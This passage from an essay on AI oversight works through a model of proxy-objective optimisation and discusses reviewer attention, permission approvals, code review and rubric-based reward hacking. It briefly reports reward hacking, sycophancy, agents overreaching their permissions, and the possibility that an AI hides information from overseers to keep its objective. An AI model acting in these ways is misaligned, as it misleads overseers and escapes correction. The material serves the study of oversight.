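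Suppose that the service starts at (2, 3, 6, 7), in that order, and that no attribute can fall below zero. These starting levels are invented for illustration. Utility is 18, and the squares add up to 98, so there is almost nothing to spare. The proxy objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. The system might then take the service through these states:

| State | Proxy objective | Overseer's utility |
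|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 6, 7) | 5 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The service passes through the best possible state, where utility is 20, and keeps going. The final step is the worst tradeoff, raising the proxy objective by only 0.14 while lowering diversity and well-being by one point each.

The floors make a large difference. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4, the service would end at about (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4). The overseer's utility would be 19.7, higher than at the start, even with half the attributes missing from the objective. This is why Theorem 2 requires an unmentioned attribute that can fall a long way.

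The result also depends on the assumption that the system optimizes only its proxy objective. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume instead that training has given the system some of the overseer's priorities, so unmentioned attributes get a reduced weight rather than zero. They prove that such a system still puts too little effort into those attributes. The amount of harm depends on the weight. If the recommendation service gave diversity and well-being half the weight of the other two attributes, it would end at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19. The overseer would be worse off than at the start only if the weight were below about 35 per cent.

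### When revising the objective works

An overseer who revises the objective needs to know which attributes matter most in the present state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by sensitivity, which is how much utility changes per unit of resource moved into an attribute:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

In the example, raising any attribute by one unit adds one unit of utility and uses $2s_i$ units of resources, so the sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, the sensitivities are 0.25 for revenue, 0.17 for engagement quality, 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for well-being. When the service reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivities for revenue and engagement quality have fallen to 0.07, while those for diversity and well-being have risen to 0.5. Leaving diversity and well-being out of the objective was reasonable at the start, but they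 have become the most important attributes because the system let them fall.

In the interactive version of the model, the overseer can step in at the end of every revision interval, which has length $\delta$. They see everything that has happened so far and then keep the proxy objective, replace it or turn the system off. A new objective can still include only a limited number of attributes, so once it is full, the overseer can add a forgotten attribute such as diversity only by dropping another.

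Revising the objective doesn't help against the worst possible system. Before the overseer can react, such a system might destroy a huge amount of an attribute that the proxy objective leaves out, for a tiny gain in that objective. According to Proposition 3, the only safe choice is to turn the system off immediately, which yields no benefit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when it needs the resources to raise its objective. They prove in Theorem 3 that if the overseer picks the $J$ most sensitive attributes, and the proxy objective values them as the overseer really does, any small change that raises the proxy objective also raises true utility. This is because the system moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. The result holds only near the starting state,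 because sensitivities change as the system acts.

Proposition 4 covers repeated revisions over time. If the system changes the world at a speed below $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is the time between revisions, the system can move the state by at most $\varepsilon\delta$ before the next revision. As long as a move of this size stays within the region where Theorem 3 holds, every interval brings an improvement.

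The efficiency assumption is hard for a real system to meet. A recommendation service might violate it by learning to promote posts that make people miserable but earn almost nothing extra. Frequent revision would then no longer guarantee an improvement.

Even an efficient system can mislead an overseer who looks only at the proxy objective. Suppose the service takes resources from diversity alone and reaches (5, 5, 1, 7). The proxy objective is 10, the same as at the ideal state of (5, 5, 5, 5), but utility has fallen back to 18. The overseer should have stepped in at about (4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 7), where diversity had become as sensitive as the two attributes in the objective.

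At that point, three attributes tie for first place, but the objective can include only two. Whichever two the overseer picks, the system might take resources from the third, so Theorem 3 no longer guarantees an improvement. Utility is 19.4, slightly below the maximum of 20. In theory, the overseer could reach the maximum by combining revision with a system that holds unmentioned attributes constant.

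### How reviewing time limits the system's speed

The overseer in this model assesses every attribute instantly and without effort. Choosing the most sensitive attributes means comparing all $L$ attributes, including those currently left out, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing the true utility function, and someone who knew that function could simply give it to the system.

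The objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out revision. A person may be able to judge that diversity now matters more than revenue without being able to write down how much everything would matter in every possible state. Such judgements take time, but the model can include that time.

Suppose the overseer needs $d$ minutes to assess each attribute and reviews all of them before every revision. The revision interval can't be shorter than the review, so $\delta \ge Ld$. If Theorem 3 guarantees an improvement within a distance $r$ of the present state, Proposition 4 requires $\varepsilon\delta \le r$. Together these give

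$$\varepsilon \le \frac{r}{Ld}.$$

This speed limit is not in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. It comes from adding an assumed reviewing time to their result, so it shows how the quantities are related rather than what any real overseer can do. With two minutes per attribute and $r$ set at 1 unit, it gives:

| Attributes | Time to assess them all | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 3 units an hour |
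| 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 0.3 units an hour |
| 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 0.03 units an hour |

Going from 10 attributes to 100 cuts the safe speed tenfold. There is no threshold at which the overseer suddenly fails. The number of attributes one person can handle depends on how fast the system moves, much as the number of dials a person can monitor in Senders's attention budget depends on how fast the dials fluctuate.

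The distance $r$ isn't fixed either. A cautious choice is the smallest move that could change which attributes rank highest. At (2, 3, 6, 7), engagement quality is 3 and diversity is 6, so the shortest distance to a tie between them is $(6-3)/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1 units. Four attributes take eight minutes to assess, so the service could safely move about 0.27 units a minute. At roughly (4, 4, 5, 6.5), the shortest distance to a tie is only 0.7 units, and the safe speed is a third of what it was. A system moving at a constant speed could therefore become too fast to oversee. The overseer has the least room for delay when the system has already made most of the available improvements.

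The limit is also too high if the system keeps running during the review. The overseer's first reading is $Ld$ minutes old when they finish the last one, and they rely on it for another $Ld$ minutes until the next revision. The ranking stays valid for that whole time only if the speed limit is halved. Pausing the system during each review avoids this, but its average speed still can't exceed $r/(Ld)$, because it can move only $r$ between reviews that each take $Ld$ minutes.

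The overseer also needs time for other things. Cummings and Guerlain proposed capping missile operators' workload at 70 per cent of their time. If the same cap applies to the overseer's reviews, 100 attributes take four hours and 46 minutes instead of three hours and 20 minutes.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one human, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If that person is available half the time, 100 answers take 200 periods on average, which would halve the safe speed again. The agents can also search for missing information themselves. In simulations, coordinating when the agents search, work or ask cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules. But Wang and colleagues assume that each agent knows what information it lacks, and an agent whose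 objective leaves out community well-being has no reason to ask about it.

### Whether the overseer must assess everything

A full review every time may be unnecessary. Because the system's speed is limited, an attribute far from the top of the ranking can't reach it immediately. At 0.1 units a minute, well-being at 7 needs at least 28 minutes to draw level with engagement quality at 3, so checking it every eight minutes would waste time. An overseer could use the last reading to decide when to check each attribute again, as people watching dials seem to do, and so check more attributes. This is safe only if the AI system is the main cause of changes in the attributes. A scandal or an election could lower well-being on the service much faster than the system would.

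In some cases, probably no way of consulting the overseer can avoid the growth with $L$. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves that people and AI systems sometimes can't agree on a set of objectives without exchanging an amount of information at least proportional to the number of objectives. The proof uses unrelated objectives. Real attributes often overlap, so a person might assess ten related ones in much less than ten times the time needed for one.

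Overlap also reduces the harm from leaving an attribute out. Wang and Huang point out that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one. If thoughtful engagement also makes a community happier, a system that raises engagement quality will somewhat improve well-being without being instructed to. They expect systems to keep neglecting unmeasured qualities as long as some of these are only partly related to the measured ones.

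A larger problem is that $L$ itself can grow. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an AI system can use adds at least one quality to check, and that some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the system passes the output of one correctly to the other. With $T$ tools, the number of qualities is at least

$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that interact. If a tenth of them do, 10 tools produce about 15 qualities and 100 tools produce 595. At two minutes each, the review goes from about half an hour to almost 20 hours, and the safe speed falls about 41-fold. The formula is an assumption rather than a measurement, and a given overseer might not care about every interaction. Still, someone who gives an AI system more tools should expect the overseer's job to grow faster than the list of tools.

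The time per attribute is the least certain number in these calculations. Two minutes may be plenty for advertising revenue, which is a figure on a screen, but far too little for well-being. Reviewing time also doesn't measure how accurate the review is. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats the person giving feedback as a communication channel of limited capacity, which turns what they want into a judgement and that judgement into feedback. On this view, an overseer who hurried through 100 attributes could meet the time limit and still convey too little about what they want.

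### How far the comparison with alarm floods holds

Unmentioned attributes can decline together, much as variables do in a plant upset. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) lists the spread of abnormal conditions through physical connections as one of the four main causes of alarm overload. Attributes in the model are similarly connected because they all draw on the same resources, so diversity and well-being fall together when the recommendation service goes from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (7, 7, 1, 1). With 98 unmentioned attributes, the overseer might see dozens decline at about the same time.

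An operator whose condenser has failed should deal with that failure, not with each alarm separately. Similarly, an overseer who saw diversity and well-being decline would do better to recognise that one narrow objective is causing both declines, and to turn the system off while working out a new one. Trying to fix each decline separately would be worse because the objective has room for only two attributes, and each repair would take resources from something else.

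An overseer needs an overview to see this. At Milford Haven, the control panel's graphics did not give operators the overview they needed, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. An overseer with a hundred separate readings could also lack an overview. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) uses the sequence of alarms to work out how parts of a plant connect. The order in which attributes decline might similarly help show where an AI system is getting its resources.

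The comparison is weaker for noticing the problem, because an operator in a flood has too many signals, while an overseer may have none. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that contracts leave some things out because nobody can observe them, verify them at a reasonable cost or describe them unambiguously, and they compare this to objectives for AI systems. Designers who leave an attribute out of an objective because they can't measure it will have trouble putting an alarm on it for the same reason. One of the two attributes missing from the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is community well-being, which they call "extremely challenging" to measure.

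Slow measurements can delay revisions far more than limited attention does. Suppose an overseer can assess all 100 attributes in three hours and 20 minutes, but can learn about well-being only from a survey that takes two weeks. The overseer then can't revise the objective in response to a decline in well-being for at least two weeks, which is about 100 times as long as the assessment takes. Hiring a second overseer would barely shorten that delay.

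An attribute that nobody has thought of is worse still, because it isn't on the list to review. If the recommendation service's objective included everything except well-being, the service would end with a utility of only 17.3, below its starting level. An overseer who checked the other three attributes perfectly would see all of them at about 5.8 and might conclude that the system was doing well. Similarly, the level reading for the drum at the top of Toledo's crude oil tower settled at a harmless-looking 69 per cent while water spilled into the naphtha outlet, although the drum had an instrument and well-being would not be measured at all.

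An overseer may have more time than an alarm operator, though. At the peak of the Toledo flood, an alarm arrived about every two seconds. If a recommendation service changes slowly enough for weekly revisions, an overseer can assess 100 attributes in about 8 per cent of a 40-hour week, and could assess 840 even if the work were capped at 70 per cent of their time. For a system this slow, the evidence about overloaded operators is mostly irrelevant, and the difficulty is finding out what is happening to the attributes.

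This advantage depends on how fast people let the system act. Physics largely determines how quickly a drum fills, but a company chooses how often its AI system changes what people see, and it may want to go faster than its overseer can follow. Many changes to a recommendation service are reversible, but that doesn't help enough. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that the frequency of revision matters in the model even when changes can be reversed. Presumably this is because reversing a change restores the attributes but doesn't undo the time people spent without them, such as a community's miserable month.

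Finally, unlike a refinery, an advanced AI system might withhold information from its overseers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that it could do this to keep its current objective if it predicts a revision. Wang and Huang offer two unproved conjectures about systems that make evaluation harder. They also suggest that more capable systems will be harder to evaluate even if they don't try to deceive, because their work is more complex. This would increase $d$ in the speed limit. If each attribute took twice as long to assess, a more capable system would have to act at half the speed of the one it replaced.

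## Checking how well people keep up with the AI systems they oversee

How fast an AI system can safely act depends on how long its overseer takes to assess each attribute, and researchers can only find that out by measuring real people. Some of the closest evidence comes from software developers, many of whom already oversee AI systems at work. They approve or refuse commands before a coding agent runs them, and they review the code it writes. Neither task involves revising an objective, but both show how carefully people check an AI system that produces work faster than they can read it.

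### What approval rates can show

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked for permission by default. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 per cent.

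These high approval rates don't show whether people read the requests. Suppose a user should refuse three commands in every 100. Someone who reads each request and judges it perfectly approves 97 per cent. So does someone who refuses three in 100 at random, but that person catches only about 3 per cent of the bad commands. If only one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent, and someone who approved 97 per cent would be refusing mostly harmless commands.

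The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but Claude Code may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and its user base has grown and changed. Users reject 39 per cent of its plans, so they don't approve everything they see, though plans may need changing more often than commands do.

The 97 per cent approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking, since it doesn't count the quarter of interactive sessions that start in a mode that skips permission requests.

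### Planting a dangerous command

A better way to measure attention is to plant bad commands and count how many people catch them. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

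The low rate at the start is more striking than the decline, because tiredness can't explain why five out of six testers missed the command early on. But they had no project of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing permission requests with an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

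People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which simulated a day of 18 actions by an AI agent. Participants who reviewed the agent's requests as they came up caught 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They each saw about seven such actions, and someone who keeps finding problems has a reason to keep reading. A test with many planted problems may therefore overestimate how well people do at work, where bad commands are rare.

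People can also approve unsafe actions because the approval request gives them too little information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 39 when the prompt included more information in a chronological log. Arranging the same facts differently reduced this to 29, about a quarter of the unsafe requests, but that further improvement could have been chance. Participants also became slightly less willing to approve legitimate requests.

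A reviewer can learn almost nothing from some commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. It analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative; a few involved both. These reports leave out cases where a user read the request and prevented the damage.

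An organisation can test its own reviewers in a similar way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting proposals with serious errors and blocking them before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. Approving a long command very quickly would be better evidence of inattention than a high approval rate.

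### How oversight changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops), while more experienced users interrupted around 9 per cent.

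Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let routine steps run and intervene when something goes wrong. Console operators work similarly, leaving most variables to automatic controllers.

That interpretation is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a dangerous mistake. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Interruptions could also rise even if people were watching less closely, because someone who no longer approves each step can stop the agent partway through a task only by interrupting it.

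The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged at least five a day.

*SWE-chat* (2026) reports a lower rate in sessions that Anthropic did not collect, with users interrupting Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns. They more often waited for it to finish and then told it what to correct. Correcting afterwards works well for code that they can still change, but would be too late for a deleted database.

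### Why asking about everything could be less safe

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a system that asks about everything could let more harm through than one that asks less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a model. An automatic guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the guard escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person. The chance that this person catches a dangerous action at review number $\ell$ is

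$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, or the number of reviews before they start to tire. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. By the 45th review the chance is 60 per cent, and from the 65th onwards it is 20 per cent.

Turan simulated reviewers with three capacities on a set of 125 actions:

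| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when only some actions are escalated to the reviewer, because each extra review makes later ones less reliable. Suppose that 20 dangerous actions are waiting and the reviewer has begun to tire. Putting another action ahead of them lowers the chance of catching each one by two percentage points, so on average 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 more dangerous actions get through. The extra review improves safety only if that action has more than a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous, even if the reviewer is certain to catch it.

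This is a modelling result. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people, and proposes a human study as the next step. The reviewer in the model also never recovers from fatigue, while a real one could take a break.

The percentages in the table also depend on which actions were tested. Turan deliberately included many hard cases and counted 83 of the 125 actions, or two-thirds, as dangerous. Everyday coding presumably involves far fewer dangerous commands, so the safest share to escalate would probably be much lower than 64 per cent. What counts as dangerous is also debatable. When Turan had a language model label the actions from three points of view, it labelled 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one.

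Anthropic's planted commands give a rough check on Turan's curve. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early on, a lower share than Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. But their catch rate fell much more slowly than the reviewer's, by about 12 percentage points over 50 requests, or 0.24 points per request.

Even that slow decline could make some requests harmful, if the requests caused it. Suppose one dangerous command is still to come. An extra request before it lowers the reviewer's chance of catching it by 0.24 percentage points, but also gives the reviewer a 17 per cent chance of stopping the command under review, if that command is dangerous. If both commands would do equal harm, the request is worthwhile only when the command under review has more than about a 1.4 per cent chance (0.24/17) of being dangerous. Many routine commands are probably well below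 that, so the measurements tentatively support Turan's conclusion, though not the particular curve.

### Twice as much code to review

Developers usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were averaging 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

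The usual signs of trouble barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. Judged by these figures alone, the company coped well with twice the output.

Reviewers were less thorough, though. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

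Combining these figures shows roughly where the extra work went. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. Similarly, the professional operators in the alarm experiments kept up with urgent alarms by spending less time on the rest.

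A flat revert rate can hide a fall in quality because someone has to notice a fault before undoing it. If 4 per cent of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of those, the revert rate is 2 per cent. It stays at 2 per cent if the share of faulty changes doubles to 8 per cent but developers revert only a quarter of them. Less careful review could both let more faults through and leave fewer people who know the code well enough to spot them.

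Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. They couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

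Other faults take longer to appear. A security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it, and confusing code may only cause problems when someone has to change it. *SWE-chat* found that in sessions where users relied entirely on the agent to write code, the code introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone.

None of this proves that quality fell at the company. Automated reviewers checked about 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 per cent, and may have caught many of the faults that people used to catch. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They regard the company as close to a best case, since it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

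Elsewhere, merging code without review seems to be less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost no pull requests without review, whether a person or an AI agent wrote them. Projects that skipped reviews seemed to choose by risk, merging 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes.

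But people can complete a review without being careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people continued to review about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, while human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests. This could mean that reviewers were paying less attention, or that more of the code needed no comment.

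### Adding what an objective left out

Reviewers of commands and code judge what an AI system does but do not change its objective. A closer example of revision is reinforcement learning with rubrics, which trains language models by rewarding better answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, and another language model checks which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The rubric is therefore a proxy objective, and any quality it leaves out is an unmentioned attribute.

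Those qualities can get worse during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical experiment in which judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), 90.2 per cent of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something. The trained model met more of these criteria by writing longer answers with more claims, but it did worse on criteria about what to avoid.

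The judges were language models, so their preferences don't show what patients or doctors would have chosen. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar conflict using physician criteria held back from training. The trained model covered more rubric points but did worse on the physician criteria, so a developer who watched only the rubric score would have seen an improvement. The model's answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria.

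Adding a criterion may not help. Suppose developers notice that a model gives careless medical advice and start rewarding answers that tell the user to see a doctor. The model can then add a standard disclaimer to every answer without improving the advice. A criterion that penalises the careless advice itself would be harder to get around, but someone has to recognise the problem well enough to describe it.

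Several methods automate this work. DR Tulu, a system described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), keeps generating rules against exploits that appear during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the rubric in response to the model's answers, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in it before training begins. Rubric Dropout ignores a random selection of the existing criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit a fixed list.

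Automation is attractive because the lists can become too long to review by hand. With ten criteria for each of 10,000 prompts, a developer would have 100,000 criteria to review. At two minutes each, reviewing them all once would take more than a year and a half of 40-hour weeks. Many criteria are generic and repeat across prompts, which would reduce the work, but a person still couldn't review them all between training steps.

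These results compare trained models, so they can't show whether a person who can keep ten criteria up to date could also manage 100. Researchers could test this by removing a few important criteria from rubrics of different lengths and training a model on each rubric. They could then show people the models' answers and measure how many of the missing criteria people identify and how long it takes.

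## Choosing ways to keep objective revision within one person's attention

Nobody has measured how many attributes one person can keep up to date in an AI system's objective, so anyone organising this work has to rely on guesses. Deploying the system more slowly would give the overseer more time, and AI assistants could do some of the checking, though someone would then have to check the assistants. The other choices change what the overseer watches, how often, and when to give up and stop the system.

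### Admitting only attributes that could change the objective

Teams that rationalise alarms reject any alarm that gives the operator nothing to do. An overseer can use a similar test by requiring someone to say, before an attribute goes on the list, what change in it would make them revise the objective. If no reading would, the two minutes spent checking it are wasted. Removing 30 such attributes from a list of 100 would cut a full review from 3 hours 20 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes.

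An overseer should usually decide when to revise the objective by comparing attributes with one another, because a fixed threshold goes out of date. In the recommendation service, diversity at first matters more than engagement quality only if it falls below 3. Once the service has raised engagement quality, that threshold rises to about 4.1, so an overseer still waiting for diversity to fall below 3 would step in too late.

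The test also excludes concerns that nobody can yet put into words. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. A tester with only that feeling could not have said which attribute had to change, or by how much. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, the other results looked good, and users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it. Three days after completing the rollout, it began to withdraw the update.

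An overseer should therefore leave room on the list for unexplained concerns and treat them as a reason to pause and investigate. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative signals even when its metrics look good. Complaints that match nothing on the list suggest that the test has excluded something important. But they won't reveal every omission, because people may not complain about a harm they enjoy, such as flattery.

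### Checking some attributes less often

An overseer can save far more time by less often checking attributes that change slowly or matter little. Suppose 10 of 100 attributes need hourly checks, the other 90 need weekly checks, and each check takes two minutes.

| Schedule | Work in a 40-hour week | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 every hour | 133 hours 20 minutes | 333% |
| 10 every hour, 90 every week | 16 hours 20 minutes | 41% |

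Checking everything hourly would take five people if each spent no more than 70 per cent of their time on it. One person can manage the mixed schedule and have more than half the week left. But this assumes the system runs only while the overseer is at work. If it ran day and night, checking the ten hourly attributes alone would take 56 hours a week.

How often to check an attribute depends on how soon it could change the objective. A weekly check is enough if that would take at least two weeks. If it could happen in a day, an overseer who checks weekly might not find out until four working days later. Even a slow attribute may be worth checking often if its loss would be very harmful or hard to reverse.

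This schedule fails when an attribute starts changing faster after someone has classed it as slow. An AI system could easily cause this by taking resources from attributes that its objective leaves out. The overseer would notice when a weekly reading had moved much further than expected, but by then the attribute may have been declining for days. The overseer should then check it hourly.

Spreading the 90 weekly checks through the week shortens the delay when several attributes decline together, without adding any checks. Suppose nine of the 90 start to decline at once, as attributes left out of the objective often do. An overseer who checks two or three an hour, in random order, would reach the first of them after about four working hours on average. If the overseer did all 90 checks on Monday morning, the average wait would be about 20 working hours. An attribute that declines alone would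 take about 20 working hours to find on either schedule.

### Merging attributes into groups

If the overseer merges 100 attributes into ten groups and can assess each group in two minutes, a full review takes 20 minutes. But a group's average can hide a collapse in one attribute. Suppose a group has ten attributes, all at 7, and one falls to zero. The average drops to 6.3, which could pass for ordinary variation. If the other nine rise to about 7.8, the average doesn't change.

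Putting the average into the objective is riskier still, because the system may then gain by sacrificing one of the attributes. Suppose a group consists of diversity and well-being, both at 4. Each point of diversity takes one unit of resources, each point of well-being takes two, and the group has 12 units. The system can raise the average from 4 to 6 by putting everything into diversity, which leaves well-being at zero. It would have less reason to do this if each extra point of diversity took more resources than the last. Still, including an attribute in the objective does not necessarily protect it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, identify a condition under which an objective that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic.

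Attributes that have moved together in the past may not continue to, so merging them carries some risk even if it seems safer. Neth warns in *Against Proxy Optimization* that correlations between attributes can vanish when a system optimises one of them. For example, long visits to a website might indicate satisfied users until the site is optimised for visit length and becomes hard to leave. User approval was similarly misleading for ChatGPT, where OpenAI found that thumbs-up ratings are often useful but can favour more agreeable answers.

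A better summary shows the lowest member of each group next to the average, and the overseer opens a group only if that member crosses its limit. This rule can cause false alarms. If each of 100 readings has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrongly low, 63 per cent of reviews will contain at least one. Opening a group of ten takes another 20 minutes, which doubles the length of the review. Merging reduces the demand on the overseer's attention, but someone still has to measure every attribute.

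If the members of a group drift apart while their average stays steady, the overseer should split the group. Checking the individual members of one randomly chosen group in each review would help catch this drift.

### Dividing attributes among several people

Four people with 25 attributes each could finish a review in 50 minutes. Like an airspace sector, a list of attributes is easiest to split where little crosses the boundary, but attributes that draw on the same resources can all affect each other. When four people divide 100 attributes equally, 3,750 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or about three-quarters, are split between two people.

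Suppose one overseer watches revenue and engagement quality and another watches diversity and well-being. If the service's scores on these four measures go from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (7, 7, 1, 1), the first sees a success and the second sees a collapse. Neither sees that the service is trading well-being for revenue and diversity for engagement quality.

Assigning revenue and well-being to one overseer, and engagement quality and diversity to another, would show each a gain and a loss. But suppose the service takes resources only from diversity, which falls from 6 to 1, while revenue rises from 2 to 5, engagement quality rises from 3 to 5, and well-being stays at 7. The first overseer sees revenue more than double with no loss of well-being and has every reason to approve. Neither overseer sees the trade between revenue and diversity.

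A coordinator can recover some of the overview. If the objective has room for two attributes, each of the four overseers can name the two most sensitive attributes in their own share. The two most sensitive overall must be among those eight, and the coordinator can compare the eight in 16 minutes. The whole review then takes 66 minutes, about a third of the time one person would need.

This works only if all four judge sensitivity on the same scale, and people may exaggerate the importance of whatever they are responsible for. The coordinator could test for this by giving several people the same few attributes and comparing their answers. Another warning sign is that overseers keep reversing each other's revisions. The most worrying sign is that everyone reports good results while complaints about the system as a whole increase.

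Testing parts separately creates a similar problem. OpenAI says each change in its ChatGPT update had looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company tested the combined model but had no specific test for sycophancy. Reviewing changes together therefore helps only if someone checks for the problem they cause.

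### Holding unmentioned attributes constant

Instead of checking whether unmentioned attributes have changed, the overseer could require the system to leave them alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in Proposition 2 why this would work. They define the proxy objective as

$$\tilde U(s_J) = U\bigl(s_J,\, s_K^{(0)}\bigr),$$

where $s_J$ is the levels of the attributes in the objective and $s_K^{(0)}$ is the starting levels of all the others. If the system keeps the others at those levels, the proxy objective always equals the overseer's true utility. Every gain in one is then a gain in the other, however long the system runs.

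The gain may be small, because any excess resources in the attributes held fixed stay there. In the recommendation service, holding diversity at 6 and well-being at 7 uses 85 of the 100 units. The best use of the remaining 15 gives about (2.7, 2.7, 6, 7), with a utility of 18.5, compared with 18 at the start and a possible 20.

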